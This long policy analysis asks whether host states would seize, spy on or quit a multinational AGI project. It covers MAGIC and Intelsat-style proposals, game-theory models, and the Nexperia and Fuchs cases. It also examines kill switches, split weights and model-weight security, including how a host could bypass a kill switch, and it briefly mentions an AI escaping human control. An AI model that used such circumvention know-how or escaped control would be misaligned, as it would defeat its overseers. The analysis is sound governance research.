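# Would host states seize, spy on or quit an international AGI project on their soil?

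## What joint AGI projects are, and why a host state might turn on one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. Private companies lead the effort to build it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed that governments build it together in a joint AGI project, which a number of states would fund and oversee. Such a project would need data centres, staff and a headquarters. The state where these are located is the host state, and the other members are its partner states.

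The usual objection to joint AGI projects is that, as their systems approach the power to let one state dominate the rest, the host has more reason to take them for itself, and its partners have more reason to copy the work or leave. Each of these acts is a defection, meaning a breach of the agreement for one's own gain. Because the project is on its soil, only the host can commit seizure, which means taking control of the machines, models or staff against its partners' will, by force or by law. Any member can commit espionage (copying the project's secrets while the project continues) or withdraw (leave openly).

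### A shared laboratory or an inspectorate

People who write about international control of AI use two older institutions as models. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, states jointly pay for and run machines that few of them would build alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its member states' nuclear facilities.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "CERN for AI" as a single civilian development effort that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, possibly across several sites. Under an "IAEA for AI", companies and states would keep building their own systems, and an agency would check that they followed agreed rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) similarly distinguishes a body that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance from a project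 that gathers leading researchers to work together. The two can coexist, as in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which combines an inspectorate for national AI rules with a US-led project in which allies would carry out the largest training runs.

The choice between an inspectorate and a shared laboratory affects what a state can gain by defecting. A state that cheats an inspectorate uses machines it already owned, and the inspectors must notice in time. In a shared laboratory, the partners have put money, researchers and know-how into one place, and in the strictest designs they have also closed their own programmes. A host that seizes the laboratory therefore gains what the others contributed and leaves them with little to fall back on.

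### The main proposals

The strictest and oldest design is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", along with a draft treaty. That design takes its name and voting structure from Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two leading rivals work together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that includes neither the US nor China.

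| Proposal | Members | Site | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | Open to all states | A neutral, secure country; Singapore is the example | No voting rule; a narrower group does the most sensitive research |
| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders: US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others may buy in | Half the compute in the US, half in other founding states | 52% of votes for the US, 15% for the other founders together |
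| Goldstein and Salib: US-China lab | US and China | Unspecified | No voting rule; each side gets its own version of the model |
| Abecassis and colleagues: bridge powers | Mid-sized AI economies, without the US or China | Data centres in member states, as far as possible | Collective governance |

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to have a monopoly because a system could acquire dangerous abilities while it is still in training, so auditors who examine a finished system may come too late. They would outlaw training runs outside the consortium above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and have member states verify one another's enforcement. Their plan therefore uses an inspectorate's methods to protect a laboratory's monopoly. Miotti's *Taking control* (2025) again presents MAGIC as a "CERN for AI" and puts the threshold at around the size of ChatGPT.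 MacAskill's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27, a thousand times higher than Hausenloy and colleagues do, and lets members exceed it with the project's permission.

Hausenloy and colleagues see Singapore as an attractive host because of its technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They set aside whether states would agree to the scheme and don't discuss what happens if a host seizes the facility or a member withdraws. Miotti adds a kill switch for shutting down AI systems, but it is meant for emergencies in which an AI becomes dangerous.

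MacAskill's plan makes the opposite bargain over the site. It gives the US a lot because MacAskill thinks the most likely alternative is a US project with no partners. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These include which principles to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its chip industry, to keep open the chance that China might join.

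Goldstein and Salib try to remove the incentive to seize a joint lab. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the US and China could both always have the best one, and neither could use it to dominate the other. Their lab would merge a leading company from each country, produce one base model, and tune it into a Chinese and an American version. The two states would also split inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally. A government that seized the lab would already have the current model, but it would gain the staff, the training cluster and the next model.

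The bridge-power plan has a different problem, because its members would start with far less AI compute (specialised chips and the data centres that hold them) than the US. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of the world's total at about 75% in 2025, against 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. They argue that pooled machines, shared training costs and well-chosen research bets could still bring the members to the frontier. No single member would hold everything. But a project that starts so far behind is unlikely to lead to world domination, so its hosts would have less to gain from seizing it.

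A fifth proposal, *A Joint International AI Lab*, comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) look for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities for the most dangerous pathogens, and compare a shared lab with a national "AGI Manhattan Project".

As of December 2026, companies still build the leading AI systems, and joint AGI projects appear to exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) found that political will was lacking even for a treaty that would only restrict dangerous AI.

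### Five premises and their weak points

Two writers do raise the threat of seizure, both while designing something else. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues for companies with shareholders all over the world. One advantage he claims is that wealthy and powerful investors would give other countries more confidence that the host will not "seize the project's assets when the stakes become high". MacAskill imagines the US taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists, and proposes kill switches and split weights, which no state could unlock alone, as protection. Neither sets out the whole argument. It needs five premises:

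1. AGI may give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all rivals.
2. The host has physical possession of the project.
3. No court or army can reliably compel the host to give it back.
4. The gain from defecting grows as the AI becomes more capable.
5. The members foresee all this and act early.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the fullest case for the first premise. Whoever builds AGI decides which principles it follows and whose orders it obeys. If the AGI then improves itself fast enough to produce superintelligence (an intelligence explosion), the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. Forethought calls this speculative, and allows that bottlenecks may slow AI down and competitors may soon catch up. A joint project would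 still have rival companies and national programmes, and Bostrom thinks no version feasible today would be big enough to have a commanding lead. Abecassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that some freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain abilities. A three-month lead is decisive only if AI improves enormously in that time, so the premise depends on an intelligence explosion, and AGI alone may not be enough. Still, a host's leaders could be tempted by the advantage even if they were wrong to believe in it.

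Possession is easier to establish. The host controls the police, the roads and the power supply around a data centre, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. But the host may hold only part of the project. MacAskill's plan puts half the machines outside the US, and Bostrom would also spread data centres across jurisdictions. How much this protects the project depends on the host. A country with three-quarters of the world's AI compute could seize its half of the project and find other chips at home. Singapore could seize a MAGIC facility, but it could hardly keep it from a great power that wanted it back.

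A host could seize the project without a raid, by acting under its own law and citing national security, and an international court would have no police to send. Bostrom points out that the US government can already use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose what their products can do and put government orders first. This premise overlooks, however, that partners can deter a host they cannot compel. MacAskill lists threats that other countries might use to bring the US into a joint project: withholding chips and the machines that make them, closing markets, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, even war. Partners could respond to a seizure with the same measures, and four of his nine founding countries are included for their place in the chip supply chain. But an embargo on new chips does not stop the chips already installed, and military threats lose their force once the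 host has the advantage that everyone feared. The third premise is therefore much stronger late in the project than early on.

Sole control of an AI may not become more valuable as the AI becomes more powerful. Bostrom argues that if AI brings astronomical wealth, a small share already meets nearly every ordinary want, and the owner of ten solar systems is hardly worse off than the owner of a thousand galaxies. He gives this argument limited weight, since many people and states care about rank as well as comfort, and a promise of galaxies may seem unreal to a government in a crisis. Defecting may also become riskier as AI advances, because partners with more to lose will retaliate harder and a more capable AI is more dangerous to seize in a hurry.

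The last premise means that a joint project could collapse long before it built AGI. A partner that expects the host to seize the project at the final stage must act at the stage before, and a host that expects the partner to act has a reason to move earlier still. Goldstein and Salib describe the same pressure between rival states, where the one that falls behind is tempted to attack before the leader's superiority becomes permanent.

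Foresight can also help to hold a joint project together. MacAskill suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they negotiate with the US, so that they can demand safeguards while they still have bargaining power. States also have a reason not to leave early, since they would lose their vote and much of their view of what the host is doing. And governments may not anticipate an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks US leaders are more likely to regard AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet than to expect one. Leaders who think that way feel little temptation to seize the project, though they might change their minds quickly, when the machines are already on their soil.

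### When would seizure pay?

A toy model shows how the second, third and fourth premises fit together. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let V be the value to the host of sole control, s the share of V that the host receives if it stays in the project, C the cost of its partners' retaliation, and p the chance that a seizure succeeds. Staying is worth sV. Seizing is worth pV − C, if the host pays for retaliation whether or not it succeeds and gets nothing else when it fails. Seizure pays when pV − C is greater than sV, which is to say when

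p > s + C/V.

In MacAskill's plan, the US share s is 0.52. If the punishment C is 20 and the prize V is 100, the host should seize the project only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.72. If the AI becomes more capable and V doubles to 200, the threshold drops to 0.62. At V = 1,000 it is 0.54, and it keeps falling towards 0.52 as V grows, because the fixed punishment shrinks relative to the prize.

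That result depends on the punishment staying fixed. If C doubles along with V, the threshold remains at 0.72. To rule out seizure altogether, the partners would have to threaten a loss of at least 48% of V, since the threshold then reaches 1.

The host's own share also restrains it. If the other eight founders split their 15% equally, each would have just under 2%, and a host with that share would have a threshold of only about 0.22 at V = 100, though it would be far less likely than the US to hold on to the project. Still, a large share gives the most powerful host a reason to stay, although it looks like a concession to that host's strength.

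The model leaves out at least three things, two of which move the threshold in opposite directions. One is the fear of being pre-empted. If the host sees a one-in-four chance that a partner will wreck the project first and leave the host with nothing, staying is worth only three-quarters of sV, and the threshold at V = 100 falls from 0.72 to 0.59. Another is the danger that the AI escapes human control. If a rushed seizure adds a one-in-ten chance of that, and the prize is then worthless, the threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.80.

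The third omission, probably the most serious, is the difference between a share of profit and a share of power. A state with 52% of the equity receives about half the income, and under MacAskill's rules it also wins most votes. Yet it cannot dominate the world through a project whose major decisions need its partners' consent. If the host wants domination, staying gives it almost none of the prize, so s is close to zero and the threshold at V = 100 is 0.20. If the host mainly wants wealth and safety, a 52% share may already give it nearly everything it could use.

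Aarne and Petrie built a similar model for a different kind of defection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with an added processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Their game has two equal blocs, each of which can keep an AI agreement or secretly cheat. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc. Victory in the race that follows a breach is worth U(W), while defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to defect wins it. The agreement is stable if

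P(W|D) < 1 / (U(W) × (1 − P(doom))).

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the limit is 0.74, so a state would need odds of about three to one to justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a middle value. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value victory at between 2 and 10, and a state content with its present position would value it at near 1. They also say that cheating is never worthwhile if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their inequality implies that the threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third in this example.

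If retaliation does the host no harm, the two models are nearly the same. Sole control is worth 1/s times what the host gets by staying, where s is the host's share. A share of 52% gives a U(W) of about 1.9. Aarne and Petrie consider defection extremely tempting when U(W) is about 2 or higher, unless the risk of catastrophe is high. With their P(doom) of 0.1, the host's threshold would be 0.58.

Aarne and Petrie's reassuring figure of 0.74 does not easily apply to a host that seizes a joint project. In their model, each bloc keeps its own chips, so when inspectors catch a cheat quickly, the other side can start racing at once and the cheat's chance of winning stays close to one half. Partners that had closed their own programmes to join MAGIC would have nothing to race with. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that they treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Most states would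 rather lose to other people than to a runaway AI, so defecting is somewhat more attractive to them than the model implies.

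## Seizure by the host state, and what could prevent it

A practical test of seizure is whether the host's government has replaced the project's governing board in deciding what the machines do. The host can seize the project in this sense without changing who legally owns it.

A host state clearly meets this test if its troops occupy a data centre and give the engineers orders. It also meets the test if it issues an emergency order to the company that runs the machines and that order lets a minister overrule the board, even if no official enters the building. A host that only withholds its partners' access may have broken the agreement, but it has not seized anything as long as the board still chooses the training runs and the host uses the models only as the rules allow. It has seized the project if it defies the board and starts running the models for itself.

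### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) faced the same problem in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advised the US State Department on the control of atomic energy. They thought inspection alone could not provide security, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would itself mine uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on explosives. Each of those plants would have to be on some nation's soil.

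In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard and colleagues relied on the location of plants and stockpiles to limit the harm from a seizure, because a United Nations guard "could be little more than a token" against the host country. The Authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

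The plan was also meant to slow down any country that tried to seize a plant. The Authority would keep its stockpiles small and, where it could, store material in forms unsuitable for bombs. A country that seized a plant would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Its rivals could use that time to prepare, because the seizure would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal".

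The plan had a weak point at the start, because all the important plants were in the US and building others would take years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presented this to American readers as an advantage, since a breakdown during the transition would leave the US "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Other countries would have had to trust the US until enough plants had been built elsewhere to balance those on its soil. They never had to decide whether to take that risk, because the Soviet Union would not give up its veto over enforcement, and the American plan was dead by early 1947, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

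AI suits this plan better than uranium does in one respect, because models are so easy to copy that every site could hold one. But there would be no year of warning, because a host that seized a finished model and enough chips could use it the same day. Balancing the chips between sites is also hard while most of the world's AI compute is in the US.

### Iran's uranium and a Dutch chipmaker

France could withhold uranium from Iran without seizing the Eurodif enrichment plant, because France already ran it. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium on French soil, according to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today. Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output, and later paid another $180 million for future deliveries. Iran cancelled the deal after its 1979 revolution. It later asked for the uranium,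 around the time the two countries settled their financial claims in 1991, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran kept an indirect 10% stake. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the stake gave Iran no access to technology and no right to uranium, and that France was blocking Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. Iran had walked out first and had accepted those terms in 1991, so the case is poor evidence that hosts cheat. It does suggest that a partner's shares are worth little when only the host can operate the plant. Iran has cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

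The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia is closer to seizure. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, which makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions while ordinary production continued (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive and put a Dutch lawyer in control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026).

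The government cited serious failures of governance and the danger that Europe would lose crucial technology. Any host of an AGI project could give similar reasons, sincerely or not. The Netherlands is a stable democracy and one of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, so choosing a law-abiding host does not rule out this kind of intervention. The ministry announced the order only on 12 October, twelve days after the minister issued it, and the factories kept working throughout, so a seizure may not be as obvious as Barnard and colleagues had assumed.

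Pressure from China had some effect. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) pointed to steps China had taken to secure the supply of chips. But the court's measures outlasted the order, and a year later Wingtech was still fighting to regain control.

CERN has a protection that both companies lacked. Its agreements with France and Switzerland make its premises inviolable and broadly shield its property from the hosts' courts and officials. Eurodif operated under French law alone. In *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982), a French court considered whether the company could freeze loan repayments due to Iran.

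If an AGI project had CERN's immunity, a minister could not use an ordinary emergency law against it without openly breaking a treaty, which would give the project's partners a clear signal to act. But immunity would not stop a government that is willing to break the treaty, or one that cuts off the project's electricity. In MacAskill's version, the project would hire private companies to develop the AI, so the host could give its orders to those companies instead, unless the treaty protected them too.

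### Where to put the machines

A small, neutral host, such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, could hardly keep what it seized, but its weakness also exposes the project to other states. A great power could invade, or pressure the host's government into issuing an order like the Dutch one, which would be easier and much less visible. A neutral site therefore makes sense only if the great powers deter one another from taking it.

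The alternative is to disperse the data centres across several countries. Bostrom argues that a government is less likely to attempt confiscation if it knows that important assets abroad will remain out of its reach. Other hosts could also retaliate by seizing the machines on their own soil.

The risks of seizure and spying depend heavily on where the best model is stored. If only one site has a complete copy, its host can seize it and leave the other hosts without one. Keeping a copy at every site prevents this, but it also gives every host a model worth seizing and gives spies more places to try.

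Because Nexperia had operations in both the Netherlands and China, the Dutch state did not gain full control of it, but the dispute has been breaking the company up. In September 2026, a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). Wingtech maintains that the latest Dutch ruling has no legal force in China, Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported. An AGI project that broke up in this way would become several national projects, each with a copy of the same model.

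### Kill switches

A kill switch would let foreign states shut down a data centre remotely. In a version Bostrom describes, M foreign countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send the data centre regular signed messages. The machines run only while messages from at least N of those countries keep arriving. The host could not prevent a shutdown by cutting the cables, because that would block the messages and stop the machines.

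Suppose that nine foreign states hold keys and the data centre needs messages from four of them to keep running. In general, if M states hold keys and N messages are needed, M − N + 1 states must stop sending messages to shut it down, which here is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. No single state can halt the project, but a host that seizes it needs only four of the nine to keep sending messages.

A determined host has other ways to get around the switch. The data centre is on its territory, so it can prepare in secret to replace the parts that check the messages. It can also copy the model weights to chips that have no switch, which would be easy for the US and hard for Singapore. Since the messages are periodic, the machines would keep running for some time after the last valid set. If the interval is a week, the host may have most of a week to copy what it needs.

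The switch can also be used for blackmail, because it works whether or not a halt is justified. Six key-holders could stop a project whose host had done nothing wrong and demand a larger share of the profits, or a hostile outsider could pressure the six. Each idle day does more damage as the project nears AGI, so the threat grows at the same time as the temptation to seize the project. A host that fears blackmail may even seize the project to remove the switch.

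Some invented probabilities show the trade-off. Suppose each of the nine states decides independently, with an 80% chance of joining a halt after a real seizure and a 20% chance of joining an attempt at blackmail. If the host can frighten or bribe the key-holders, each state's chance of joining a halt after a real seizure falls to 50%.

| States needed to halt | Messages needed to run | Halt after a seizure | Halt after a seizure, if the host has frightened or bribed key-holders | Halt for blackmail |
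|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | over 99.9% | 91% | 26% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.7% | 75% | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 91% | 25% | 0.3% |

If six states must agree to use the switch, blackmail almost never succeeds, but the switch fails three times in four against a host that can intimidate them. If only three must agree, the switch nearly always works against the host, but blackmailers succeed about a quarter of the time. Real states would not decide independently, because allies tend to act together. This makes both blackmail and a failure to respond more likely than the figures in the six-state row.

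Giving each member an off switch for only its own share of the chips could limit blackmail. A member with a tenth of the chips could then threaten to shut down only that tenth. But a host with half of the chips would keep that half after a seizure, whatever its partners did.

### Split weights

Splitting the weights would protect the model itself. Forethought suggests encrypting them and dividing them among the nine founders, so that six must agree before anyone can unlock the model, but only "if technically feasible".

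The mathematics of dividing a secret is well established. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one other point on the line. One point is useless alone, since lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points fix the line and reveal the secret. For a rule of six, the line becomes a curve of the form

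f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any six points determine the curve, while five reveal nothing about s. In practice, s would be the key that decrypts the weights, since the weights themselves are far too large to handle conveniently in this way.

Under this rule, the US would need five other founders to unlock the model. Four founders could block this by refusing together, so the safeguard also creates a larger opportunity for blackmail than Bostrom's six-state switch does.

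The main weakness of encrypting a model's weights is that a computer ordinarily cannot use them until they are decrypted, which must happen in a data centre on some host state's territory. The problem is worse during training, which changes the weights at every step, so they stay decrypted inside the machines for the whole run, which may last months. The host can wait and seize the model while it is running. Special processors could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but they would have to withstand a government with physical possession of them and excellent laboratories. Even if they did, the host would still have the staff, who know how to train another model.

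Split weights therefore work best for protecting a finished model that nobody is using, but the project's most valuable asset will usually be the model it is training or running.

### Owners with a stake in independence

Bostrom's open global investment model, in which a company has shareholders all over the world, would give powerful people in the host country a reason to oppose seizure. The model is an alternative to a joint AGI project, but a joint project could borrow its methods. Different classes of share might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and any one foreign country could own at most perhaps 20% of the company. The host would promise, by treaty if possible, not to nationalise the company, and holding companies abroad might own some of the intellectual property.

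Bostrom compares this with how multinational companies protect investments in countries with uncertain rule of law, by making prominent local families co-owners. Those families lose money if the state confiscates the business, so they use their influence to defend it. The approach also relies on existing property law, which makes it quicker to set up than a new treaty organisation.

He admits that AGI companies may be easier targets than the arms manufacturers that governments leave in private hands. They could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for mass unemployment. He suggests that pension funds and governments hold some of the shares, partly to reduce this resentment.

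A deeper problem is that investors mainly defend their returns, so they are probably a better protection against a government that wants money than against one that is frightened or ambitious. A host that wants power can take control of the models and keep paying dividends, much as governments direct arms manufacturers without owning them. Domestic shareholders might even welcome the seizure if they expected it to make their country dominant. Foreign shareholders would object, but they have little influence over the host's politics. Wingtech owned Nexperia but could not prevent the Dutch intervention, and Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

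### Retaliation

The remaining safeguard is to punish seizure. When the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a version of the atomic plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance. His list of offences, which Evatt relayed in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, included seizing any plant that belonged to the authority. Baruch saw that penalties would mean little if a great power could veto them, but the Soviet Union refused to give up the veto.

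A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), tries to avoid that deadlock. An international body would concentrate most of the world's advanced compute in a few closely monitored sites. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the machines off, so the host and its friends could not veto a shutdown. If the switches failed, individual states could still launch missile strikes on the data centres, which would be built in remote places to limit civilian deaths. The proposal extends an idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it.

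With nine members, 30% means three states, the top row of the table above. The proposal therefore protects well against a host that can intimidate its partners, but poorly against blackmail. Members with no other route to advanced AI would probably hesitate to halt a project they depend on, but a state with a secret programme would gain from every day that the joint machines stood idle.

Partners may not dare to carry out a threat of missile strikes against a host that has nuclear weapons, and a strike cannot destroy weights that the host has already copied elsewhere. They would also have to strike early. Barnard and colleagues thought that the world would have a year to respond to an unmistakable act, but the partners in an AGI project might have days, and their only evidence might be an emergency order that the host describes as a matter of corporate governance.

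## Espionage by hosts, partners and outsiders

A spy can copy the project's work without disturbing its machines, staff or voting rules. A member that spies undetected keeps its votes, its profits and its access to everyone else's results, all of which it would risk by seizing the project. But the project still has the original, so a stolen copy only lets the spy catch up. To pull ahead, the spy also needs more compute than the project has, or a way to improve the model faster.

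The toy model of seizure needs only small changes to cover espionage. V is again the value of sole control, s the member's share of V and C the cost of retaliation. Let L be the value of the stolen copy and q the chance of discovery, after which the partners expel the spy and retaliate. The spy keeps the copy either way, so spying pays when

L > q(sV + C).

With the earlier figures for the US in MacAskill's plan (s = 0.52, V = 100, C = 20) and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the copy has to be worth only 7.2, about 7% of the value of sole control, to justify spying. But partners can hardly expel a host from a project on its own soil, and if the host has only retaliation to fear, the threshold falls to 2. Better detection would raise both thresholds. At even odds of discovery, they are 36 with expulsion and 10 without it.

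### Who could spy, and what they could take

The host's intelligence services have the best physical access. They can tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre, tap the cables between sites and pressure local technicians. The chips' own security features offer limited protection because chipmakers don't design them to resist physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable states.

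Partners' staff have lawful access to the project's code and results because they need both to do research. A state outside the project has to hack in, recruit an insider or use the model as an ordinary customer would.

According to Trager and ten co-authors, people with access to an advanced model could copy its weights, train a clone on its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to build another. Stolen weights are ready to use, but they lose their value when a better model appears. Training methods stay useful longer, and a researcher can memorize the important ones and take them home, though whoever receives them must still pay for a training run.

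A model's outputs are the easiest thing to obtain. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The agencies counted millions of requests since late 2024, some sent through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and judged that the companies had saved much time and money. This is one government's account of its rivals, and the agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses. A joint project would struggle to prevent distillation because members join in order to use the model. The project could limit how many questions each member asks, but a limit low enough to stop distillation might also make the model much less useful.

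### Fuchs and Khan

Klaus Fuchs, the best-known atomic spy, joined the American bomb project through a partner, Britain, while spying for an outsider, the Soviet Union. A German-born physicist with British citizenship, he had been giving Britain's atomic secrets to the Soviets since 1941. He came to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, with the British mission in August 1944. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him.

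In June 1945, Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It didn't save more because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, too late for any response to stop the Soviet bomb.

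Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, needed even less access. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a consortium in which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium in centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs). Pakistan was not a member, but the firm had Khan translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers.

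Those designs spared Pakistan years of development and gave it a route to the bomb that did not need plutonium. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by about the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan left the Netherlands, and it tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so Urenco's members lost control of who else received their designs.

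Fuchs and Khan passed on methods, and the states they helped still spent years building factories. A state with few chips that stole training methods would face a similar delay. Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, and a state that already had large data centres might need only days to use them.

### Can a multinational project keep secrets?

Bostrom considers CERN a poor guide to an AGI project because fundamental physics has no comparable secrets to protect. A "CERN for AGI" might draw staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, and would have to stop them from taking ideas, code or models before the models were safe. He expects this to be daunting even for a group of allies.

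Immunity like CERN's helps protect a project from its host, but it also makes it harder for the host's police to search an office or prosecute a suspected spy. A treaty could oblige the project to waive immunity in espionage cases, but partners might then suspect the host of inventing such cases to get its officers into the building.

Hausenloy and colleagues would run MAGIC more like a weapons laboratory. Its networks would be disconnected from the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments so that few saw the whole design. They would undergo background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. Even member states would receive research only after a review.

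Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such measures work, because the US military kept its purpose secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military did keep the secret from the public, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal from Fuchs and other spies. Compartments might have stopped Khan, who had no need to know about the German centrifuge until someone assigned him the translation. They would have done less against Fuchs, because his own research was central to the bomb. A non-compete clause is also hard to enforce against a scientist whose home government wants the work done.

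Trager and co-authors propose narrower access, which seems more practical. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions, without holding the weights. Those who study its internal workings need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. The people who train the newest model would still need full access, but there would be fewer people to watch.

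Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may make the project less secure. They propose letting many states join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. But states outside that smaller group would lose their best way to see what the others were doing, which would give them more reason to spy.

### How secure are model weights now?

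No theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since the most skilled thefts go unnoticed. The same report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Security against espionage is usually rated on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), level 3 is likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations. Stealing AGI would surely be a top priority.

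The leading companies are well short of that. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said that isolating their systems and restricting staff access would improve security but could slow development. A joint project with outside rivals would face the same choice between security and speed.

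Level 5 may already be achievable for a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build such data centres today with proven technology if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. Those conditions suit a government running a finished model, but researchers developing the next one change their software constantly.

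Protecting research and training is harder. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft would cut the research network off from the outside world and keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, with physical limits on how much data could leave. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

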